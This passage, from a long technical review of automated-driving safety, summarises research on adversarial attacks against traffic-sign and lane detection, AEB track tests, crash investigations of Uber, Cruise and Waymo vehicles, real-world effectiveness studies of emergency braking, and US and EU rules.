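| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that creates false stop signs. By the usual frame-by-frame measure, the hiding version was about three times as successful as the false-sign version. With memory by location, the false-sign version was more successful, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding version. On detectors that the attacks were not designed for, the success rates were 64.2% for the false-sign version and 12.4% for the hiding version.

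These percentages depend on how long a car takes to store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiment showed only that one second is enough, so the researchers averaged their results over times from 0.05 seconds to one second. For the attack by Eykholt and colleagues at 30 mph, the formula gives a 15% chance of hiding the sign if the car takes one second to store it, and a 2% chance if the car takes half a second.

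The formula also assumes that successive moments are independent. A printed pattern's successes probably cluster, in which case hiding would work more often than the formula predicts. If the attack hides the sign in 80% of frames in a band, the formula assumes an 80% chance that the car stores nothing, although the other 20% of frames might be enough for the car to store the sign. The measures are therefore more useful for comparing hidden and false signs than for predicting how often either attack would work.

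Tests on two other production systems support the comparison. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports driving two cars from different brands past printed images designed to make the software mistake them for signs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took such images for the real sign. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false warning of children crossing in 97% of runs (ten runs for each scenario). The attack was newer than the hiding attacks and aimed at different signs, so the gap between 97% and 6.7% doesn't measure the effect of memory alone.

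Both studies recorded what the car displayed, not how it drove. If the display only informs the driver, a false limit of 5 km/h causes no braking unless the driver believes it. A car that adjusts its speed to the signs it reads might slow sharply, but neither study tested this on a real car.

### A misled car and its emergency brake

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, measured how a real car moved in response to lane-detection errors. They studied lane centring, a Level 2 function that steers a car along the middle of its lane, and designed a road patch that makes the software detect the lane as bending to one side. For the real-car trial, they wrote the errors the patch had caused in simulation directly into the software's output instead of laying the patch on a road. The trial therefore shows how the car moves when given false lane data, but not how often a patch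 would produce such data.

OpenPilot steered a 2019 Toyota Camry, while the car's own collision warning and AEB stayed on. The researchers drove at about 28 mph along a dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car touched nothing in ten runs without the false data, but hit the boxes in all ten runs with it, five times with its front and five times with its side.

None of the safeguards prevented a collision. The lane departure warning did not activate because it used the same corrupted lane data as the steering, a common-cause failure. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, which is too late for a driver to respond. The AEB never braked. Sato and colleagues point out that, according to the Camry's manual, the AEB acts only when a collision is extremely likely.

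Cardboard boxes are a poor target for testing AEB. Cardboard reflects much less radar energy than a metal car body, and camera software that looks for vehicles and pedestrians may not classify a stack of boxes as either. The plastic-pipe dummy in the Lexus trial by Zhou and colleagues may be a poor target for similar reasons. The Camry's warnings suggest that it detected the boxes in at least some runs, but a system may need stronger evidence to brake than to warn.

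The position of the boxes probably mattered as much as the material. They stood beside the lane, so they were in the car's path only after it began to veer. The average warning came 0.46 seconds before impact, and at 28 mph the car covers less than 6 metres in that time. It needs about 13 metres to stop at 6 m/s², so even if the AEB had braked fully then, the car would still have hit the boxes at about 21 mph. In the five side collisions, the boxes may never have been directly ahead of the car for long enough to trigger braking.

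So even a good AEB system might not have prevented many of these collisions if a real vehicle had been in the same place. The trial is reasonable evidence that AEB offers little protection when a car suddenly steers towards something close beside its lane, but weak evidence about whether AEB would brake for a car or a pedestrian straight ahead.

### Missed pedestrians on the test track

Track tests with pedestrian dummies are better evidence on that last question, because pedestrian AEB should brake for a dummy. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests by its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark track and measured how much each car slowed. They varied the dummy's clothing and the street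 lighting.

The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table gives the average speed reduction of the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, first without street lighting and then with 20 lux of it, the level US federal guidance recommends for crossings.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 20 lux |
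|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, although such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person. More light did not always help. The Honda slowed by 95% for a dummy in white clothing at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux.

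Designers of adversarial clothing aim for this same effect, but here it occurred without an attacker, and the researchers measured it in actual braking. They could not determine the cause. The detector may have missed the dummy, or the tracker or the braking rule may have rejected it, and outsiders can't distinguish these causes because the software is closed. The Subaru's results show that the problem is not inherent in AEB. They also show that a test of one car model is a poor guide to another, even at the same speed and with the same dummy.

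The institute's standard night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, did not predict these failures. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in that test, and the Subaru had earned a higher one, "superior".

The American Automobile Association's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) found similar variation in four newer cars: a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. The cars avoided a crossing dummy in high-visibility clothing in 95% of daytime tests, also at 25 mph. At night, the same clothing helped some systems, but in the worst case the car no longer detected the dummy at all.

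AAA also repeated its 2019 night-time test with ordinary clothing, and the share of collisions avoided had risen from 0% to 60%. AEB has therefore changed a good deal since Toyota built the Camry used in the trial by Sato and colleagues, which is another reason not to apply that trial's result to current cars.

### Flashing emergency lights

Light from another vehicle can also disturb a detector at night. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) followed a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers mounted flashing lights on a car and filmed it with seven driver-assistance cameras, including the one in a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They ran four public detectors on the footage but did not measure how any vehicle responded.

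The detectors recognised the car in the Tesla footage with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off. With the lights on, their confidence fluctuated, and for three of them it sometimes dropped below 0.4. In another recording, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency as the flashes. With a red and blue light, Faster R-CNN's confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames, while a blue light had little effect. In a separate test of ambient light, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight.

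Feldman and colleagues added three trackers to Faster R-CNN and concluded that tracking does not make up for the lost detections. Their study shows that the lights make detection unstable, but not that a car would lose track of the vehicle ahead. At 1.3 flashes a second, a full cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds. If the detector finds the car at least once per cycle, a tracker that keeps undetected objects for one second, as Autoware's does by default, should not delete it. Apollo's limit of 0.3 seconds might be too short.

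The researchers acknowledge that Tesla's own detector may behave differently, and that their work does not explain why radar failed to prevent the crashes. NHTSA gave them some indirect support by replying that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances.

They also developed a remedy that filters the glare out of the image and retrains the detector. On videos of emergency vehicles, it raised YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71 and its average minimum confidence from 0.18 to 0.59. Nobody has yet shown that this would make a car brake earlier.

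### Braking trials with a laboratory car

Researchers who build their own vehicle can observe both its perception errors and its braking. In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) used a small laboratory car on an indoor track with stop signs. The car located the signs with a camera that also measures distance, and braked once it had accumulated enough detections. In their attack, the researchers overlaid a patch on the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds, timed to coincide with braking.

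| Condition | Correct stops | Average braking delay in those stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack, with distance correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The correction compares the camera's distance measurement with the lidar's. When the two disagree, it relies more on an estimate based on earlier measurements. Most of the six remaining failures occurred when the patch stayed for the full three seconds, by which time those earlier measurements were too old to be useful.

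Without the correction, the result depended on how long the sign was hidden and how much of it was covered. A patch that lasted half a second prevented a correct stop in 50% of cases, one second in 90% and three seconds in all of them. Patches that covered 30% or 60% of the sign never prevented braking, because the detector still found the sign occasionally and the car needed only a few detections. This is consistent with how tracking is calculated to perform when misses are scattered.

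The successful patches covered 90% to 100% of the sign. Tsai and colleagues report no tests with a plain cover of the same size, so the pattern itself may have contributed little. The attack also began only after the car had steadily detected the sign, and a printed sticker cannot be timed this way. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since ten trials with two stops each make 20 stops per condition, not 30.

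The laboratory car travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second, a walking to jogging pace, while the researchers collected their data. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 35 centimetres from 2 metres per second, but needs about 15 metres from 30 mph. A half-second interruption therefore uses up a different share of the available distance on a road, so the percentages do not apply to full-size cars.

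## Crash investigations

Investigators of a serious crash, unlike outside researchers, can often obtain the car's internal records, so their reports can show which part of a driving system let an error through. None of the crashes below involved an attack on perception.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where she crossed.

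The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, obtained the vehicle's data. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Most of the distances are calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
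| 5.6 | 107 m | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 99 m | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 m | alternately vehicle and other | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 49 m | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 47 m | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
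| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's path |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so a count of missed detections would show almost no errors. But the software never settled on "pedestrian" as her classification, and it responded wrongly each time the classification changed.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

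Whenever the software changed the pedestrian's class, it stopped using her earlier positions. It then had no record that she was walking across the road, and had to start again from her latest position and the goal for her new class. Apollo failed similarly in the simulation by Piazzoni and colleagues, where it kept treating a jaywalking pedestrian as a new object.

Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

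### The one-second delay

Uber had limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Within these limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the point of impact just over two seconds before the collision. At that moment the software classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

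At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path and detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking beyond the limits. This started one second of "action suppression", in which the system delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

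When the delay ended, the car was less than 4 metres from her. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would merely make the collision less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the car could no longer stop within its limits when the delay began. Even if the system had started to brake as hard as it could at 1.2 seconds, braking would have built up so slowly that the impact speed would have been about 35 mph instead of 39 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

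### The safeguards outside Uber's software

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and AEB, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system's commands took priority.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the AEB would have braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

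These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but later IIHS tests found that some cars did not slow at all for certain pedestrian dummies at night. The NTSB reports that Volvo's system could handle pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. From 44 mph, that reduction would leave an impact speed of about 16 mph if the pedestrian were still in the way. So the AEB would probably have made the crash much less severe, but might not have prevented it as often as it did in the simulation.

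The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, was the last safeguard. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. In a visibility test at the site, a police officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

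Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes, and so that it can assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's AEB switched on. When Uber ran later software on the sensor data from the crash, the system recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The result shows that the sensors had collected enough information in time, but it is weaker evidence that the new software would handle a different pedestrian, because Uber had changed the software with this crash in mind.

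### A pedestrian under a robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, with many of the technical details blacked out.

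The first error was a loss of tracking. The taxi had tracked the pedestrian for about 35 seconds before the other car hit her. Its classification and tracking of her became intermittent within a second of that collision, 2.9 seconds before the taxi reached her. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, but it didn't send its first braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact.

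The taxi braked because it had detected "occupied space" ahead, without recognising what occupied it. This fallback resembles an AEB system that brakes for raw lidar points. It triggered braking so late that the taxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact.

Analysts disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, and concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues from the same figure that the taxi had time to stop if it had reacted as soon as she entered its lane. But that would have required it to detect her and request braking with no delay.

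Koopman's other argument is stronger. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian who was standing in traffic and lost track of her just after a car a few feet away hit her. The system could have treated this as a warning. If it had braked at 6 m/s² when the other car hit her, it would have stopped in about 5 metres, more than 15 metres short of where it later struck her. These distances are hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the first collision. Exponent does list the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor, but it also believes a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

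The second error occurred after the impact. The taxi's software used the most recent tracking data to work out where the taxi had been hit. The taxi's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of the pedestrian, leaving only a raised leg visible, and the track placed her beside the taxi. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. If it had classified the collision as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop.

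Three other safeguards could have kept the taxi still:

- **The map.** The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but an error in the map made the software reject the location.
- **The side camera.** The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible throughout. The system detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them.
- **Remote staff.** The taxi started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it stopped, before anyone at Cruise's remote assistance centre could respond.

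The taxi finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. The company said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the taxi would have stayed where it was if it had been running the updated software.

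### Wrong predictions about visible vehicles

Cruise had already recalled software after one of its taxis hit a bus in March 2023. The bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible connection, pulled out in front of the taxi. The taxi first detected both sections, but then the rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's April *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the taxi braked too late to avoid hitting it.

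Keeping a hidden object on the tracking list is usually a safeguard, but here the taxi gave more weight to its prediction for the hidden section than to its observations of the section directly ahead. The recall report does not mention a separate emergency brake or explain why no other check corrected the prediction in time.

A self-driving taxi operated by Waymo had a related failure in Phoenix in December 2023, when it touched a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the risk to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. In both crashes, the software wrongly predicted how two connected bodies would move because it used a rule that works for ordinary vehicles.

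### A pole, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The Robot Report gives the speed as 8 mph. The perception system had assigned the pole a low "damage score", which appears to be an estimate of the harm that hitting an object would cause. Such a score would let a car drive through leaves or over litter without braking, but if the score is too low, the car can hit an object it has correctly detected.

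*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) quotes the recall's other conditions for a collision. The pole had to be in the taxi's intended path, with no hard road edge on the map between the pole and the driving surface and no other object nearby that the taxi would avoid. A road edge on the map could therefore have prevented the collision despite the wrong score. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes two remedies: a software update for poles and similar objects, and improvements to the map.

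Waymo's taxis also hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. It attributes them either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded, but doesn't say how many were of each kind or give any further cause. The collisions are good evidence that the error recurred, but they can't show which part of the software needed to catch it.

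Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo taxi that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026 and could not drive through it. According to NHTSA (2026), the defective software may let the vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water. If the taxis slowed because of the water, the system detected a hazard but responded wrongly, much as it did with the pole.

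The NTSB is investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo taxi hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The agency has not determined the cause, so the case cannot yet add to this evidence.

### What crash records leave out

Investigators usually start from a crash, so they seldom learn how often the same error caused no harm. Suppose a fleet's software misclassifies pedestrians 100,000 times and one of those errors leads to a collision. Investigators would correctly identify the error as a cause, but the risk of a collision per error would be only 1 in 100,000.

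According to the Tempe report, Uber's test vehicles had travelled the same route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had not designed the software to expect any of them to cross. Yet none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded across all its test locations involved a test vehicle hitting a pedestrian. The report does not say whether the software usually responded adequately, the operators took over, or the pedestrians waited. An error that an attentive operator corrected would be much more dangerous in a driverless car.

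Another driver ran into the back of the test vehicle in 25 of those 37 incidents. Some of these crashes may have happened after the test vehicle braked for a phantom object, an error that has also led to complaints and recalls. The report does not give a count of such crashes. Crash records can understate the harm from phantom objects because the vehicle with the perception error appears as the one that was hit.

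Some failures are also too rare for a company to discover by driving. Cruise estimated that its collision detection software could contribute to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven just over 5 million miles. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one such crash in 5 million miles was between about 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to October 2023 would have been weak evidence that the fault was absent.

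Errors that don't cause a crash are sometimes reported, but only if somebody notices them. NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians after two crash reports and two public reports of taxis encroaching on people in crosswalks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which its taxis entered motorway construction zones and mentions no collisions. The software had failed to recognise the zones, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

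Twelve of those 13 cases happened on two days, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat an error in the same conditions. An error that causes no harm the first time may therefore recur many times within hours, and the later cars may have less room to avoid a crash.

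## Emergency braking on the road: crashes prevented, false alarms and legal requirements

Police reports don't record the collisions that AEB prevents, so researchers estimate how often it works by comparing the crashes of cars with and without it. The best recent estimates are that production systems prevent about half of rear-end crashes but a much smaller share of collisions with pedestrians.

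### Counting crashes that did not happen

The largest studies come from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. One of them, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 US states.

The analysts did not know how far each car had driven, so as a substitute they counted the crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, assuming that a car's own AEB does not affect these. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 115,248 times, and other vehicles hit them from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 58% lower with AEB. After adjusting for the car's model year, the driver's age, the weather and other differences, the analysts estimated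 a reduction of 49%.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) divided the same crashes by severity. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of crash | All | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% fewer (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% fewer (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% fewer (36.2–46.9) |
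| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% fewer (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% fewer (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% fewer (1.5–17.8) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, "all" means all crashes with a reported injury. The analysts suggest that AEB prevents a smaller share of the worst rear-end crashes because these often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. Newer systems work better, reducing rear-end crashes by 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023, compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017.

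AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark, in bad weather and on curves. It was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a heavy truck, although the samples were small. It did worse on roads with speed limits below 35 mph, even though slower cars need less room to stop. But cars don't always travel at the speed limit, so this result is weak evidence of how AEB performs at different speeds.

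PARTS knew which cars had AEB but not whether it was switched on, so these estimates probably understate what a working system does. But they could overstate the benefit if needless or very hard braking causes more drivers to hit AEB-equipped cars from behind, because that would add crashes to the comparison group. If crashes in that group rose by 5%, a true reduction of 47% in rear-end crashes would appear as 49%, and a true reduction of 4% in pedestrian crashes would appear as 8.5%. PARTS cites a check against mileage data that supports its choice of comparison, but the method cannot measure the harm from needless braking.

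German insurance data also suggest that AEB prevents rear-end crashes. *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), by the German insurers' accident research body, UDV, examined crashes with injuries and costs of at least €15,000. Collisions with a vehicle moving ahead or waiting made up a quarter of the crashes in which no car had AEB, but 12.5% of those in which every car had it. If AEB prevented no other kind of crash and the groups were otherwise alike, it would have reduced these collisions by about 57%. But the AEB group contained only 160 crashes, of which 20 were collisions of this kind.

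### Pedestrians, darkness and speed

Estimates for pedestrians vary much more. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with pedestrian AEB, but no difference at night on roads without street lighting. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) gives more of IIHS's results by lighting conditions and speed.

*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) compared 2,160 collisions with pedestrians and 3,374 with cyclists in Sweden, using the same kind of comparison group as PARTS. The table shows the reductions in both countries, with 95% margins of error for Sweden.

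| Conditions | Pedestrians, US | Pedestrians, Sweden | Cyclists, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 20% ± 10 | 20% ± 10 |
| Daylight | 32% | 20% ± 12 | 20% ± 12 |
| Darkness | 33% on lit roads, none on unlit roads | 17% ± 18 | 20% ± 25 |
| Lower speed limits (Sweden: 10–50 km/h) | not given | 20% ± 13 | 18% ± 15 |
| Higher speed limits (US: over 50 mph; Sweden: 60–120 km/h) | none | 20% ± 29 | 43% ± 28 |

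The Swedish figures for darkness are too uncertain to show that AEB helps at night. *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems for pedestrians*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall), found no reduction in crash risk in darkness.

Part of the gap between 20% in Sweden and 8.5% in the US may come from how the figures were calculated. The Swedish figure comes from raw counts that weren't adjusted for the driver or the age of the car. The same calculation on the January PARTS data gives a reduction of about 26%, compared with 9% after adjustment. Newer cars differ from older ones in many ways besides AEB, so the adjusted figure is probably the better guide.

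Amin and colleagues also found no reduction in injuries when a collision still happened. About 12% of the pedestrians in the hospital data had serious injuries whether or not the car had AEB. The researchers suggest that AEB either avoided the collision completely or did not brake at all. The database includes only crashes with an injury, which could also explain this. If AEB slowed some cars enough that nobody was hurt, those collisions would be missing, and the remaining ones would look as severe as crashes without AEB.

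Track tests also show that how well automatic braking works depends on light and speed. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, most cars with the middle rating, "advanced", avoided a dummy crossing the road when driving at 12 and 25 mph with high beams on, but most struggled with low beams. At 37 mph, none of them avoided a dummy walking along the road.

### Why carmakers accept missed detections

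Amin and colleagues note that earlier studies had predicted AEB would reduce pedestrian deaths by 84% to 87%. One of their explanations for the shortfall is that systems may be tuned to avoid repeated false alarms and so fail to brake when they should.

Carmakers have a strong reason to be conservative about when automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates, because a car almost never needs it. If a car drives 400 hours a year and its AEB decides ten times a second whether to brake, it makes 14.4 million decisions a year. If one in a million were wrong, the car would brake needlessly about 14 times a year, while most drivers go years without a rear-end crash. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence or waiting longer before braking, but both cause the system to miss more real hazards.

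In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) of Mobileye, which makes camera systems for driver assistance, describe this compromise and how to replace it. They write that AEB brakes so abruptly that a false alarm frightens the driver and may cause a rear-end crash. Carmakers therefore tuned it for extremely few false alarms and accepted more missed vehicles. At the time, they also limited it to low speeds, where needless braking is less dangerous.

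AEB systems of that period typically braked at a time to collision of one to two seconds. A car that starts braking at 6 m/s² one second before it would hit a stationary obstacle can stop in time from up to 43 km/h. From 80 km/h, it would still hit the obstacle at about 54 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed braking earlier and more gently, whenever the gap became too short for the car to stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard. A false alarm would then cause only a mild slowdown, so designers could accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real vehicles. They estimated that this would eliminate about 99% of rear-end crashes. The reasoning about false alarms is sound, but the 99% was a projection by a company with a product to sell. Earlier braking also doesn't help with an object that the sensors never detect.

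### Deciding whether a stop was needless

To find out how often AEB brakes needlessly, carmakers record long drives in ordinary traffic and judge whether braking was justified each time the system braked or would have braked. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* explains why human reviewers disagree in these judgments. Some ask whether the driver would have wanted the car to brake, some whether the situation was dangerous, and others whether a collision would otherwise have occurred. A reviewer may also approve of braking for a phantom object because something else in the scene looked dangerous.

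The paper replaces the reviewer's judgement with a calculation. It assumes that the car followed its actual path but kept its acceleration constant instead of braking. If the car would then have hit the other road user at their real position, the intervention was justified. Doubtful cases count as false alarms, so that the method does not miss a dangerous one.

A simple AEB applied to drone recordings of traffic would never have braked in 35,961 km of motorway driving. At junctions it would have braked at least 169 times in 602 km, or about once every 3.6 km. Many of the drivers were probably about to slow down anyway. The calculation assumes that the driver would not have braked, so it can count an intervention as justified when the driver might call it a false alarm. Two studies could therefore report very different false-alarm rates for the same AEB.

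### Complaints and recalls

Some false alarms still occur on the road. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. By June it had received 758. Also in February, the agency began investigating about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that AEB had braked for no reason. Six of these complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. In 2024, NHTSA extended the Honda investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles.

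The first complaint counts amount to one per 1,200 Teslas and one per 6,100 Hondas. They don't measure the rate of needless braking, because most drivers never complain and publicity prompts others to. The Tesla complaints also involved braking with driver assistance on, so the cause may have been the cruise control rather than AEB.

Carmakers have recalled cars when they could identify a fault. Mazda recalled 35,390 Mazda3 cars in 2019 because their AEB could detect obstacles that did not exist. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. These cases show that a phantom object can make a production car brake hard, although neither is known to have involved an attack.

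### What the law requires

According to UDV, since 7 July 2024 the EU has required every newly registered car and van to have AEB that responds to other vehicles, and since 7 July 2026 it has also required AEB that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. Each requirement began two years earlier for new vehicle types.

UN Regulation 152 contains the technical tests. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h, but at 60 km/h it may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. In daylight, the car must avoid hitting a crossing pedestrian at speeds up to about 30 km/h. The carmaker must also show that the system is designed to brake only when a collision is imminent.

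The US standard, FMVSS 127, is much more demanding. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 with a compliance deadline of 1 September 2029. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, AEB must brake at forward speeds above 6.2 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. The requirement applies up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly. Some pedestrian tests are run in the dark.

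FMVSS 127 also has two tests for false alarms, both at 50 mph. The car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. AEB must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either test. Steel plates and parked cars are well-known causes of false alarms, but a system could pass both tests and still brake for a shadow, a picture of a pedestrian or false lidar points.

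The standard may not take effect in this form. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review it. NHTSA made small corrections in November 2024 but denied the petitioners' other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The government then postponed the corrections' effective date from 27 January to 20 March 2025 (J. J. Keller Compliance Network). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April 2026 that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply.

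Even when fully in effect, the rule would prevent only a small share of road deaths. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) cites NHTSA's estimate that it would save about 360 lives a year, out of more than 40,000 deaths.

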